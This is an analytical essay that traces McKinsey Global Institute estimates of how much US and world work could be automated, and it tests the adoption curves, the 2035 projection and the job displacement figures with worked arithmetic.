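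The early limit of that range, 2035, is the year in the headline of Estrada's column on the 2026 study. MGI once gave 2035 as the fast extreme for the world, and now gives it as the date of its main estimate for the United States. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a high-wage country should reach a given level of automation before the world as a whole. In the December 2017 scenarios, the United States was already ahead, at 23 percent in 2030 against 15 percent worldwide.

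Past changes in employment offer a rough check on these speeds. An increase from zero to 23 percent between 2016 and 2030 is about 1.6 percentage points a year. *Jobs lost, jobs gained* puts agriculture's share of US employment at 60 percent in 1850 and less than 5 percent in 1970, an average fall of just under half a point a year. The shift was faster in China, where a third of the workforce left agriculture between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.3 points a year.

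MGI's US midpoint was faster than either of them. That pace is still possible, because a farm worker who moves to a city changes home and occupation, while an office worker whose software takes over some of her tasks may change neither. But MGI based its speeds on how fast products have spread, and the history of how fast work has changed would suggest a slower pace.

### Whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did

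By using past adoption curves, MGI assumes that AI will spread at a speed within the range of earlier technologies. A 2026 working paper from the University of Oxford, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, supports part of this assumption. It finds that the S-curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, have very similar shapes.

The researchers tested several formulas by hiding the later part of each technology's history, forecasting it from the earlier part and comparing the forecast with what happened. The most successful was the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists first used to describe the growth of living things. It allows adoption to slow down more gradually or more sharply than it took off. The forecasts were typically between half and twice the actual level, even when the researchers started from only 5 percent adoption and looked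 decades ahead.

MGI's range looks reasonable by that standard. After nine years, the illustrative fast and slow curves reach 88 and 18 percent, or about 40 percent multiplied and divided by 2.2. The gap between the scenarios is therefore similar to the error that remains in a good forecast. A single midpoint is unlikely to be much more precise. If an estimate of 50 percent is right to within a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent.

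The Oxford result has two limits when applied to AI. The forecast works only for technologies that have already reached 5 percent adoption, but MGI has to include activities for which no product exists yet. The database also contains only technologies that reached maturity, so it can show how successful technologies spread but not how often promising ones stall.

#### Reasons to expect faster adoption

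Much of AI is software, and most office workers already have a device that can run it or connect to it. A new language model can therefore be available to every customer on the day of its release, whereas dishwashers and industrial robots have to be manufactured and delivered. Language models also write software, including the code that connects them to a firm's other systems, so they could shorten the second stage as well as the fourth.

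One purchase may also cover many activities. A company that has bought an AI assistant to draft letters can start using it for meeting notes without a new contract. In the Bass model, adoption for the second activity then starts above zero. If 10 percent of employers already have the necessary product when an activity becomes worth automating, the slow curve is shortened by about six years, and adoption reaches half after ten years instead of 16. On the fast curve, the head start saves less than two years. If MGI starts every activity at zero, its late scenario could be considerably too late for work that general-purpose software can do.

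#### Reasons to expect slower adoption

In *Skills reset for the AI age*, McKinsey expects the gains from AI to depend less on breakthrough inventions than on how organizations redesign their workflows and how quickly people's skills adapt. Its five-year estimates for the skills people use at work vary greatly with the pace of adoption. In the midpoint scenario, automation could take on roughly a quarter to a third of the hours spent using those skills. In a faster scenario, it could take on as much as 60 percent for the most affected skills.

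Electricity is the usual historical example of a slow redesign. At first, many factory owners used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. Much of the benefit came only later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Somebody counting the factories with electric motors would have seen rapid adoption long before production changed much.

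MGI's method has a similar weakness. In the 2024 appendix, F(t) is the "installed base fraction", the share of possible users who have the product, but MGI uses it to estimate the share of hours that the product takes over. A firm may have the software and use it for only one letter in ten. The slow move to cloud computing shows how large the gap between having a technology and relying on it can be. In the 2026 report, Ramírez and colleagues define adoption more strictly, as the deployment of technology in real work activities and workflows.

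If 88 percent of employers have bought the technology after nine years but use it on average for only half of the work it could do, automation absorbs about 27 percent of the illustrative job's hours, not 53 percent. Historical ownership curves would not show this shortfall, however well MGI had fitted them.

Liability can have the same effect. If software misses a tumor on a scan or approves an illegal loan, the company using it may have to pay for the harm, so it will probably want a person to check each decision. The company then uses the software, but its employees still work many of the same hours.

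Regulation can stop adoption altogether in some places. If only a licensed professional may sign a document, an employer can't automate the signing just because a competitor has bought better software, so the imitation effect in the Bass model doesn't apply. The formula, however, always takes adoption to 100 percent eventually. If rules or liability permanently kept 30 percent of employers from using the technology, the fast curve would reach about 62 percent after nine years instead of 88, and 37 percent of the illustrative job's hours would be automated.

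MGI's 2024 appendix mentions such barriers, including talent shortages, organizational structures, regulation and customers' willingness to deal with a machine. But MGI accounts for all of them, along with costs and integration, with the Bass formula, which has only two parameters. The barriers affect the results only to the extent that they also slowed the earlier technologies. This is reasonable for ordinary caution and delay, which have affected almost every technology. It works less well for a barrier that affects some occupations much more than others, such as professional licensing, because the appendix describes only one range of adoption speeds for the whole economy.

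Governments can also change the speed of adoption. The Innovation Research Caucus (2025), in *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, examined past barriers for the horizon-scanning team of Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, to learn how to overcome them in future for AI, digital technology, robotics and bioengineering. If government efforts to overcome such barriers work, the historical curves are too slow for the technologies that governments choose to promote. Tighter rules would slow adoption, and a formula fitted to past technologies could not predict either effect.

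The arguments for faster adoption apply mainly to software, while those for slower adoption apply to both software and robots. Delivery robots have to be manufactured, and a warehouse owner's current equipment may have years of use left. A single range of adoption speeds could therefore be too slow for some office work and too fast for much physical work. Office work would count for more in the total hours, because nonphysical work made up most of the technical potential for automation that the McKinsey Global Institute found in 2025.

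## 2023 to 2025: How generative AI raised the estimates

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable language model, GPT-4, four months later. Both are generative AI, software that learns patterns from huge amounts of data and uses them to produce new text, images or computer code. Anyone could now give a computer an instruction in plain English and get a usable answer, which the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) had not expected so soon.

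MGI's revised ratings appeared in June 2023 in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*. The researchers kept their 2017 rule that an activity counts as automatable only if machines match people in every capability the activity requires. They applied it to about 850 occupations and more than 2,100 work activities across the world economy.

### Language arrives four years early

MGI had previously named 2027 as the earliest year machines might understand language as well as the median person. In 2023 its experts changed that date to 2023. They also set earlier dates for machines to match the median person, and the top quarter of people, in many other capabilities.

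These changes raised the estimated share of the world's working hours that could technically be automated from about 50 percent to between 60 and 70 percent. McKinsey attributed the increase largely to generative AI's ability to understand language, which people need for activities that fill about a quarter of all working time.

Reading well was the only ability machines had lacked for work such as summarizing a long contract, so all the time spent on that work became automatable at once. The automatable share of a roofer's work hardly changed, because the obstacles there are steep slopes and irregular materials, which better reading does not help a machine handle.

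The table below shows estimates of how much each type of activity contributed to the increase. The changes in potential come from McKinsey's report and its accompanying chart, *Automatic for the people*. The shares of working time are MGI's 2017 figures for the United States.

| Type of activity | Increase in potential (percentage points) | Share of US working time | Contribution to the total (percentage points) |
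|---|---|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 33 | 7% | 2.3 |
| Applying expertise | 34 | 14% | 4.8 |
| Dealing with customers, suppliers and others | 21 | 16% | 3.4 |
| Collecting data | 11 | 17% | 1.9 |
| Processing data | 17.5 | 16% | 2.8 |
| Physical work in unpredictable settings | 1 | 12% | 0.1 |
| Physical work in predictable settings | 0.5 | 18% | 0.1 |
| All activities | | 100% | 15.3 |

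Adding 15 points to the earlier 50 percent gives 65 percent, the middle of McKinsey's new range. This is only a rough check, because it combines worldwide changes in automation potential with American shares of work time. But it shows that about two-thirds of the increase came from management, expert work and dealing with other people, and almost none from physical work.

Estimates rose less for data work than for expert work because machines could already do most data work. The automation potential of processing data rose from 73 to 90.5 percent, while that of managing and developing people tripled from 16 to 49 percent. The estimates rose most for well-paid jobs that require a degree, because these tend to involve a lot of expert and managerial work. These jobs had seemed safest from automation in 2017.

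McKinsey's example is a college English literature teacher, whose work includes writing tests and grading essays. A language model can draft tests and essay comments for the teacher to edit, and drafts from later models may need much less editing. The teacher could then spend more time leading discussions or helping students who have fallen behind.

Automation potential also rose in occupations with little desk work. McKinsey's *Don’t ask me, AI just work here*, another chart from the 2023 study, shows an increase from 29 to 43 percent for health professionals and from 29 to 38 percent for property maintenance. Both were still among the three least automatable groups. A likely reason for the increase is that these jobs include some office work, such as writing notes for nurses and answering tenants' complaints for caretakers.

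The ratings compare levels of ability, not reliability. A language model may write as well as the median employee and still invent a figure in one report in fifty. An employer who can't tell which report contains the error has to pay someone to check all of them.

MGI's previous forecast for language had given 2027 as the earliest date, so progress had been faster than in its most optimistic scenario. Yet in 2023 MGI narrowed the gap between its early and late scenarios for what technology can do. McKinsey's explanation was that it had become more confident about when machines would reach higher levels of capability. Some narrowing makes sense, because there is no need to forecast capabilities that machines already have. But for capabilities still to come, having underestimated the pace of progress would seem to be a reason for a wider range.

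### New dates and a new figure for 2030

MGI then ran the new ratings through its adoption model. In the resulting scenarios, half of the world's 2023 work activities would be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey gave the comparable earlier range as 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint around 2053, and described the change as an acceleration of roughly a decade. (MGI's original 2017 report had put the midpoint at about 2055.)

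In July 2023, *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues) estimated that automation could take over 29.5 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. MGI had estimated 23 percent in December 2017, so without generative AI its estimate for 2030 would have barely changed.

The figure is the midpoint scenario, although the report's summary rounds it to "up to 30 percent", which sounds like a maximum. In a footnote, Ellingrud and colleagues describe it as the average of a "very wide range", from 3.7 to 55.3 percent of US work hours automated by 2030. MGI's 2023 results therefore already included a scenario in which employers automate more than half of US work hours, but only with the fastest adoption. That scenario reaches half five years before the date in the 2026 headline.

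Generative AI added about 15 percentage points to the estimate of technical potential worldwide but only eight to the estimate of US adoption by 2030. The two estimates cover different areas, but the adoption model should produce a gap of this kind over only seven years.

#### Twelve million changes of occupation

Generative AI raised the 2030 adoption estimate most for four groups: professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), educators, creative workers and arts managers, and business and legal professionals. Each group's estimate rose by 14 to 16 percentage points. However, MGI didn't expect these groups to lose jobs. It projected 23 percent more demand for STEM workers by 2030, because companies in every industry were still moving their business onto computers.

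The McKinsey Global Institute expected the job losses to be in lower-paid work. It projected that by 2030 employers would need 1.6 million fewer clerks, 830,000 fewer retail salespeople, 710,000 fewer administrative assistants and 630,000 fewer cashiers. Much of this work was repetitive, and older software could already do it. People earning less than $38,200 a year were 10 to 14 times as likely as the highest earners to need a new occupation. So the workers most likely to lose their jobs were largely not the ones whose tasks generative AI would change most.

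In total, MGI estimated that about 12 million workers might have to change occupation by 2030. An administrative assistant who takes the same job at another firm doesn't count, but one who becomes an office manager or a computer systems analyst does. Roughly nine million of them would move into a different family of occupations, as the assistant who becomes a systems analyst does. For comparison, MGI counted 8.6 million occupational shifts during the pandemic, from 2019 through 2022.

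The headline of *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023) attributed all 12 million switches to generative AI. MGI's calculation also included older kinds of automation, online shopping, the aging population and federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy. The 12 million therefore include cashiers displaced by online shopping, whether or not generative AI affects their work. MGI did not publish a separate count of the switches that generative AI would cause, but its finding that the losses would fall mainly on repetitive work suggests that many would have happened without it.

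### Why 57 percent is not a fall from 60 to 70

The 2023 estimate of 60 to 70 percent and the 57 percent that Yee and colleagues published in November 2025 come from different scenarios and cover different places. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that MGI had become more skeptical.

The 57 percent figure comes from the late scenario for what technology can do, and it covers only the United States. In the early scenario, the US figure is 65 percent, which is in the middle of the worldwide range of 60 to 70 percent for the same scenario. McKinsey published that same worldwide range in 2023, so the estimate did not fall when early scenarios are compared.

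Two scenarios are needed even for technology that already exists because experts can watch the same demonstration and disagree about what it proves. If a robot folds a stack of identical shirts, one engineer may conclude that it has reached the median level of fine motor skill, while another wants to see it sort a basket of mixed laundry first. Such evidence counts sooner in an early scenario than in a late one. The eight-point gap between 57 and 65 percent reflects that disagreement, and the midpoint is 61 percent.

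MGI based its headline on the late scenario, the more cautious set of judgments. But it also raised the estimate by counting machines that have only worked in a laboratory as "currently demonstrated" technology. Some of these machines are not for sale, and a few may never become products. The 57 percent is therefore higher than the share of work that employers could have automated with what was on the market, even with unlimited money.

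The ratings are also about two years older than the report. *Workforce in motion* came out in September 2026 and refers to "today's technologies", but its charts give 2024 as the year of the estimates. Language models improved considerably in between. The 57 percent figure also covers only paid work, which fills about 45 percent of people's waking hours, so it leaves out housework and caring for relatives.

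#### The arrival of agents

Between the two reports, AI companies began to sell agents in the industry's narrower sense of language models that carry out a series of steps. Yee and colleagues describe agents that talk to a customer, process the transaction and coordinate the follow-up. They also mention models trained to simulate reasoning, and shared technical standards that let agents connect to other software and to one another. Yet the worldwide estimate of technical potential stayed at 60 to 70 percent.

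A modest increase could be hard to see in a range ten points wide. MGI's method may also understate this kind of progress because it rates activities one at a time. If the ratings already counted talking to the customer, taking the payment and booking the delivery as automatable, a system that does all three in a row adds nothing to the total. Such a system could still greatly increase adoption, since an employer would no longer need to connect three separate products or pay someone to pass work between them.

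### What machines leave to people

Yee and colleagues divide US work hours in two ways, by whether machines could do the work and by whether it is physical:

| Share of all US work hours | Nonphysical work | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could do it | 44% (agents) | 13% (robots) | 57% |
| Left with people | 21% | 22% | 43% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

An activity counts as physical if it requires movement or manual skill, even if it also takes a lot of thought. Surgery is physical work, for example, and a robot would have to match a surgeon's judgment as well as her manual skill to perform it. Physical tasks fill more than half of the working day for about 40 percent of US workers, including drivers, cooks and construction workers.

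The 43 percent of work hours left with people is split almost evenly between physical and nonphysical work, but for different reasons. Nonphysical work makes up 21 percentage points, and the main obstacle to automating it is the need for social and emotional skills, which about 15 of those points require. A teacher notices from a student's expression that the student is lost, and a salesperson senses that a client has stopped listening. Machines would have to read such signals as they happen and respond properly. In the other six points, machines must fall short in some other capability, such as reasoning at the level of a top expert.

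However, about eight of the 44 points that MGI assigned to agents are for work that requires some social skill. A machine may be able to reassure a customer about a late parcel even if it can't comfort a grieving family, because reassuring the customer takes less social skill.

In physical work, about eight of the 22 points left with people require social skills, as when a nurse calms a frightened patient while inserting a needle. The other 14 points stay with people mostly because robots still lack the fine motor control to grasp delicate objects or handle surgical instruments reliably, and have trouble keeping track of their surroundings.

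Some of Yee and colleagues' reasons for keeping people involved aren't technical. They point out that customers, students and patients often prefer a human, which affects adoption but not technical potential.

The cost of robots also affects only adoption. An advanced humanoid robot costs between $150,000 and $500,000 in the United States, and most need recharging after two to four hours of work. Yee and colleagues think the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use.

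Unlike HRreview's headline, Fortune (2025) distinguished technical potential from job losses on the day of publication. Radiology is one of MGI's examples of the difference. AI has become good at analyzing medical images, but the number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has expanded its radiology staff by more than 50 percent since 2016 while introducing hundreds of AI models. Radiology is a favorable case because an aging population needs more scans. Making invoicing cheaper or faster may not create as much new demand, because the number of invoices depends on how much a company sells.

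### Seven types of occupation in the United States and Europe

National totals don't show the large differences between occupations. Yee and colleagues sorted about 800 occupations into seven types, according to how much of the work people, agents and robots could each do. *How AI reshapes work and skills in Europe* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, May 2026) did the same for ten European countries that together have more than three-quarters of the region's workforce and economic output.

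| Type | Share of US workers | Share of workers in ten European countries | Average US pay | US examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-centric | 34% | 31% | $71,000 | Nurses, psychologists, firefighters |
| People–agent | 21% | 21% | $74,000 | Sales representatives, secondary school teachers |
| People–robot | Less than 1% | 1% | $54,000 | Insulation workers, drywall installers |
| People–agent–robot | 5% | 5% | $60,000 | Receptionists, medical assistants |
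| Agent-centric | 30% | 30% | $70,000 | Accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| Robot-centric | 8% | 8% | $42,000 | Stockers, welders, cooks |
| Agent–robot | 2% | 4% | $49,000 | Machine setters, bakers |

The last three types are the most automatable and cover about 40 percent of US workers. Yee and colleagues expect that people will still have to guide, supervise and verify the machines in many of these jobs. They describe the mixed types in the second to fourth rows as about a third of the workforce, but the shares they give for these types add up to only about 27 percent.

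High pay offers little protection from automation in these results. The average agent-centric worker earns only $1,000 a year less than the average people-centric worker. However, jobs that robots could mostly do pay far below average, which gives employers less reason to automate them early.

The seven types describe what machines could do with today's jobs, so an occupation can change type even if its workers don't change. For instance, a large advance in robots' fine motor skills would move some occupations out of the people-centric group, where about half of the hours go to physical work that machines can't yet do.

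#### A similar result for Europe

The technical potential for the ten European countries together is 58 percent, of which agents account for 44 percentage points and robots for 14. Individual countries range from 54 to 64 percent. As in the US report, these figures are for 2024 and use the late scenario for what technology can do.

Johansson and colleagues attribute part of the one-point difference from the United States to the mix of occupations. Europe has slightly fewer people in people-centric jobs, such as healthcare and management, and slightly more in jobs that machines could mostly do. They add that the relationship isn't exact, because industries and tasks also differ.

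The close match doesn't independently confirm the American estimate, because MGI combined employment figures from national statistical offices with the same O*NET descriptions of American jobs and the same ratings of machines. If those ratings are too generous, both results are too high. The American descriptions also leave out differences between countries in what people in the same occupation do, as they did in MGI's worldwide figure from 2017. The spread from 54 to 64 percent therefore mostly reflects how many people work in each occupation, and the true differences between countries could be larger or smaller.

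Estimated adoption in Europe is much lower than the technical potential. Johansson and colleagues assume that employers will automate about 25 percent of current work hours by 2030 in the midpoint scenario, and about 15 percent in a slower scenario halfway between the midpoint and late ones. They attribute 82 percent of the resulting economic value to agents, which account for only about 76 percent of the technical potential. Part of the gap may come from higher wages in office work, since MGI values each automated hour at the worker's pay. Robots also require more upfront investment and take longer to install.

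## September 2026: The estimate for 2035 and what it means for jobs

MGI's European study looked ahead only to 2030. *Workforce in motion*, published four months later, covers the United States up to 2035. MGI expects employers to have automated far more of the work by then. Estrada gives the share as "more than half", and other McKinsey figures allow a narrower estimate.

The 21 percent of current work hours that McKinsey expects employers to do without by 2035 already implied a total of 51 to 58 percent. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) credits the 21 percent to the September study itself. The displaced share of automated hours runs from 36 percent for Asian workers to 41 percent for Latino workers, so a national figure has to weight each group by its size. Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packers' jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce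 according to Gioino, so they must make up about 19 percent of it. The same calculation for mail sorters, with figures from EconoTimes, gives about 12 percent for Black workers. If everyone else is at 36 or 37 percent, the average is about 38 percent, and:

Share of hours automated = 21 / 0.38 = about 55 percent

This is a calculation from rounded figures, not MGI's own number, and rounding alone could move it by two points in either direction.

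### Adoption, measured against today's hours

The 55 percent looks like an estimate of adoption, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it. MGI reported a technical potential of 57 percent in 2025, and 38 percent of that is about 22 percent, while 38 percent of 55 is about 21 percent. McKinsey's descriptions are better evidence. According to EconoTimes's summary of the November report, automation adoption is similar across racial groups but its effects differ. Ramírez and colleagues also say that their job figures depend on the pace of adoption. Software can't reduce an employer's need for workers until the employer installs it, so a fall in labor demand has to start from adoption.

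The November report compares labor demand in 2025 and 2035 across about 900 occupations, and the 21 percent refers to "current" work hours. The 55 percent is therefore a share of the work people do today. It excludes hours in jobs that appear between now and 2035, so automation could take over more than half of today's work and Americans could still work more hours in 2035 than they do now.

### What it would take to reach half

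MGI gives its slow and fast cases as the number of people who may have to change occupation, six million to 16 million. That range combines the pace of adoption with its effect on labor demand, so it can't be converted into a range for hours. The top of the range is less than three times the bottom, which is narrow by MGI's standards. In its 2023 estimates, the share of US work hours automated by 2030 was 15 times as high in the fastest scenario as in the slowest. The new range probably leaves out the extreme combinations that MGI used to include.

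The adoption speeds in MGI's 2024 appendix give a rough idea of how capable machines would have to be, although the 2026 base case may use different speeds. If employers had started automating every activity in 2025, the average of the fast and slow illustrative Bass curves would reach 57 percent adoption by 2035. At that speed, machines would have to be capable of 96 percent of all work to automate 55 percent of all hours.

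That is implausible, so much of the work must already have been on its way to automation before 2025. The next table uses a more realistic mix. It starts with the 46 percent of US hours that machines could perform in 2017 and adds 15 points to reach 61 percent, the midpoint of MGI's latest range for technical potential. It then adds 19 points for better technology, a figure invented for this example.

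| Year employers start to adopt | Share of all hours | Average adoption by 2035 | Share of all hours automated by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 46% | 81% | 37% |
| 2025 | 15% | 57% | 9% |
| 2030 | 19% | 28% | 5% |
| Total | 80% | | 51% |

Employers could automate half of all US work hours by 2035 without adopting AI any faster than they adopted earlier technologies. But machines would have to be able to do about four-fifths of all paid work by 2030. Most of the automated hours would come from work that machines could already do in 2017. Progress in AI after 2030 would add little to the 2035 total, because employers wouldn't have time to adopt it.

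The example errs on the high side because it assumes that everything in the first row was worth automating in 2016, when much of it was surely still too expensive. It gives 36 percent for 2030, compared with 29.5 percent in MGI's 2023 midpoint scenario, yet it still falls short of 55 percent in 2035. MGI has therefore probably moved up the dates when it expects new capabilities, assumed faster adoption, or both.

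### From 2055 to 2045 to 2035

MGI's date for automating half of all work appears to have moved forward by 20 years in less than a decade:

| Study | Area | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | World | About 2055 | 2035 to 2075 |
| June 2023 | World | About 2045 | 2030 to 2060 |
| September 2026 | United States | By 2035 | Given only for workers who change occupation |

Only the first two rows can be compared with each other, because the third covers a single high-wage country. A headline comparing all three dates would make the latest change look much larger than it is.

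The July 2023 study of the United States is a better starting point. Its midpoint of 29.5 percent by 2030 is a rise of about 4.2 percentage points a year from 2023. At that pace, automation would reach half of US work hours in 2035. At the slower pace in the example above, about three points a year after 2030, it would reach half in 2037. The 2026 base case, at 55 percent in 2035, would pass half around 2034. By this rough estimate, MGI has brought its US date forward by one to three years since 2023, not ten.

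McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* puts the five-year midpoint at a quarter to a third of work hours. Another five years at that pace would bring the total to between half and two-thirds, which is also consistent with the estimate of half by 2035. Anyone who had followed MGI's US figures closely could have predicted that estimate.

### Why 55 percent of hours is not 55 percent of jobs

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce labor demand by the equivalent of roughly 36 million jobs. They say that 11 million workers are about 7 percent of current employees, which implies a total of about 157 million. Half of those employees' hours would equal about 79 million jobs, more than twice the estimated reduction.

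A second calculation gives a larger workforce. If 36 million jobs are 21 percent of all hours, the total is about 171 million jobs. Rounding can explain most of the gap between 157 and 171 million, and some people have two jobs. The larger total fits the published shares better, so the following table uses it to divide up today's work:

| What happens to today's work by 2035 | Share of hours | Equivalent in jobs |
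|---|---|---|
| People still do it | 45% | 77 million |
| Machines do it, and employers find other uses for the workers' time | 34% | 58 million |
| Machines do it, and employers need fewer workers | 21% | 36 million |

The middle row, augmented work, accounts for the whole difference between the alarming figure and the milder one. According to EconoTimes, McKinsey defines this as work in which "higher productivity, new activities or other mechanisms" absorb the time that automation frees.

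In December 2017, MGI converted automated hours into full-time jobs one for one, so 30 percent of the world's working hours became 800 million jobs. By that method, the 2026 estimate would mean a loss of about 94 million American jobs, but MGI now says that the conversion is not one for one.

For anyone worried about employment, this is the most important change in the method since 2017. In 2017, MGI's midpoint scenario had automation displacing 23 percent of US work by 2030. The figure is now 21 percent by 2035. Although the estimate of how much work machines will take over has more than doubled, the share of labor that employers are expected to do without has hardly changed.

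#### What people would do with the time

There is a good case for dropping the one-for-one rule. Companies whose costs fall can sell more, and accountants and radiologists kept their jobs when machines took over part of their work. But MGI expects employers to reuse a very large amount of time. Of every 100 hours worked today, 79 remain after displacement, and machines would take over the tasks that now fill 34 of those 79. The average remaining worker would need other work for 43 percent of the week.

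Some of that time would go to new duties. Estrada mentions checking AI-generated work, ensuring its responsible use and redesigning workflows. According to Ramírez and colleagues, more than 70 percent of workers could need to reinvent part of their job because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. At those minimums, new tasks would take up about a tenth of all working hours. Some workers will spend much more time on them, but most of the freed time would probably have to go into more of the work that machines can't do. For instance, a nurse who no longer writes notes could see more patients if the hospital has patients waiting.

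Productivity, or output per hour of work, provides a check on the estimate. The 41 million jobs that MGI expects the economy to add equal about 24 hours for every 100 worked today, so people would work 103 hours in 2035 (79 plus 24). If workers produce nothing extra in the 34 freed hours, the economy gets 124 hours' worth of today's work from 103 hours of labor, and productivity grows by about 1.9 percent a year. If the freed hours are as productive as any others, the economy gets 158 hours' worth, and productivity grows by about 4.4 percent a year.

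US productivity has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since the Second World War. MGI's base case therefore implies either a decade of exceptional growth or a lot of freed time that produces very little. This test is crude because it values every hour equally and ignores everything besides automation that raises productivity. Exceptional growth is possible if machines do half the work. But if the freed time produces little, employers will have a strong reason to stop paying for it.

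#### How much depends on the split

McKinsey's criteria for displacement, such as how standardized a task is and how easy it is to check, are a sensible way to judge which tasks a company could safely leave to a machine. But whether the company then keeps the worker also depends on its sales, its competitors and how easily it can give that person other useful work. Two insurers could install the same claims software, and one might cut staff while the other keeps them.

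A small change in the split would reverse MGI's most reassuring result, that job gains exceed losses. With 94 million jobs' worth of work automated, each additional percentage point of displacement eliminates almost a million more jobs. At 38 percent, employers need 36 million fewer workers, which the 41 million additional jobs more than offset. At 44 percent, the losses and gains cancel out. At 50 percent, there would be about six million fewer jobs than today.

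For Latino workers, the displaced share is already 41 percent, not far below the level at which the national gain disappears. Demand might also rise, since a company that saves more on labor can cut its prices further and sell more, so MGI's result could hold at a somewhat higher share. Still, six percentage points is a small margin for error in a judgment about how thousands of companies will behave over ten years.

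The losses would also equal the gains if the split stayed at 38 percent but faster adoption led employers to automate 63 percent of today's hours instead of 55.

### The 41 million additional jobs

Part of the new demand in MGI's estimate comes from what Ramírez and colleagues call the "human economy", jobs that are often hard to automate and in which employers already face shortages or soon could. An aging population and rising living standards would increase demand for these jobs. The AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure would add jobs in the "physical economy" and the "tech economy". Ramírez and colleagues also expect AI to create jobs that nobody can imagine yet.

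Aging is the easiest of these to project, because everyone who will be 80 in 2035 is already about 70. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 residents over 80 each need five hours of care a week, which adds up to 5,000 hours, or 125 full-time jobs. If their number grows to 1,400 by 2035, the town will need 175 carers, an increase of 50. Automation might save each carer an hour a day on paperwork, but that saving counts toward the 36 million jobs lost, so the same occupation can contribute to both the losses and the gains.

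The number of jobs that rising incomes will create is harder to predict. People who earn more spend more on restaurants, travel, healthcare and their homes, which creates jobs in those areas. But if most of the gains from automation go to the owners of AI companies, who can already buy as much of these things as they want, they will create fewer of these jobs than if they go to wages. The added jobs also depend on income growth, which itself depends partly on people finding jobs.

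The tech economy is unlikely to supply more than a fraction of the total. Private investment in AI reached nearly $345 billion worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, which the November report cites and Gioino repeats. If companies had spent all of it on American staff at $100,000 each, it would have paid for about 3.5 million jobs. The real number would be lower, because much of the money goes to chips and electricity, and much is spent abroad. Large companies' own spending on data centers could add jobs, but construction jobs end when a building is finished, so they count toward 2035 only if the building boom is still going on then.

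Most of the 41 million must therefore come from ordinary growth in demand, above all for in-person services. The estimate thus depends less on how well the AI industry does than the phrase "AI creating more jobs" suggests.

#### More jobs, fewer workers

Subtracting 36 million from 41 million leaves a gain of five million jobs, or about 3 percent. This is consistent with the November report, which projects that total work hours will grow between 2025 and 2035 by 1.4 percent for Latino workers, 2.1 percent for Black workers, 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers, based on the jobs each group holds today.

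The net gain is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the 41 million were 12 percent too high, there would be no gain. Ramírez and colleagues say only "more than 40 million" in their summary, and using 40 million instead of 41 million would cut the net gain by a fifth.

All these figures also measure demand for labor, not the number of people employed. MGI expects the United States to have more jobs in 2035 but, because the population is aging, fewer workers. Some of the 41 million jobs might therefore stay vacant. Employers who can't find staff may raise wages, which draws people into the job but also makes machines more attractive. A severe enough labor shortage would therefore push adoption of automation above the base case.

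#### Jobs that don't exist yet

The most uncertain source is occupations that don't exist yet, which MGI says it can't describe. Its usual method is to rate the activities O*NET lists for each occupation, and O*NET lists none for these. MGI relies on history instead. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, created occupations that people at the time did not foresee, and Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to do the same.

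There is strong precedent for new occupations. In 2005 few people would have predicted that companies would soon employ app developers and social media managers, but ten years later both were ordinary jobs. A forecast that included no new occupations would almost certainly be wrong. History is less helpful for predicting their number and timing. Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, and MGI's forecast covers only one decade.

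The projected net gain is five million jobs, so the forecast of more jobs in 2035 depends on occupations that don't exist yet only if they account for more than five million of the 41 million added jobs, or about 12 percent. Above that share, today's occupations would lose more jobs than they gain.

The same work could also be counted twice. Checking AI output, for example, is a new activity that could fill workers' freed time and so keep them in their current jobs, but it could also become a separate occupation. An hour of checking can count toward either the 58 million jobs' worth of reused time or the 41 million additional jobs, but not both.

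New occupations may also be automated quickly. When the first social media managers started work, no software could write their posts. But a job that AI creates in 2030 will appear when machines can already do most desk work, and employers could automate parts of it within a few years. Jobs that exist because customers want a person, or because the law requires somebody to be responsible, would probably last longer.

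### From 36 million jobs to 11 million people

MGI expects far fewer people to change occupations than jobs to be lost, because job gains within the same occupation offset much of the loss. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers. Automation reduces demand for them by 20,000, but market growth adds 15,000. The occupation shrinks by 5,000, so at most 5,000 people have to leave it. If growth had added 25,000, nobody would have to leave, even with the same amount of automation.

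If the 11 million are the sum of such net declines in every shrinking occupation, growth within the same occupations offsets about 25 million of the 36 million lost jobs. The other 16 million additional jobs would be in growing occupations, enough to employ the 11 million and leave the net gain of five million. This split is calculated from the published totals, but it agrees with Ramírez and colleagues' remark that much of the shift would take place within occupations.

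The number of people forced out could be lower still. Over ten years, many workers in a shrinking occupation will retire, and an employer who doesn't replace them needs to dismiss fewer of the rest. On the other hand, MGI treats everyone in an occupation as interchangeable. A vacancy for a bookkeeper in Arizona doesn't much help a bookkeeper who loses her job in Ohio, but MGI would not count her among the 11 million.

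As Gioino pointed out in October, the figure is close to MGI's 2023 forecast of 12 million changes of occupation by 2030. The similarity is surprising because MGI expected automation to take over only 29.5 percent of hours in 2023's forecast. That forecast had about 400,000 people changing occupation for each percentage point of hours automated, compared with 200,000 in the new one. Some of the 12 million have presumably moved already, and the earlier total also included the effects of online shopping. But most of the difference must come from MGI's assumptions that employers will reuse more of the freed time and that demand will grow more.

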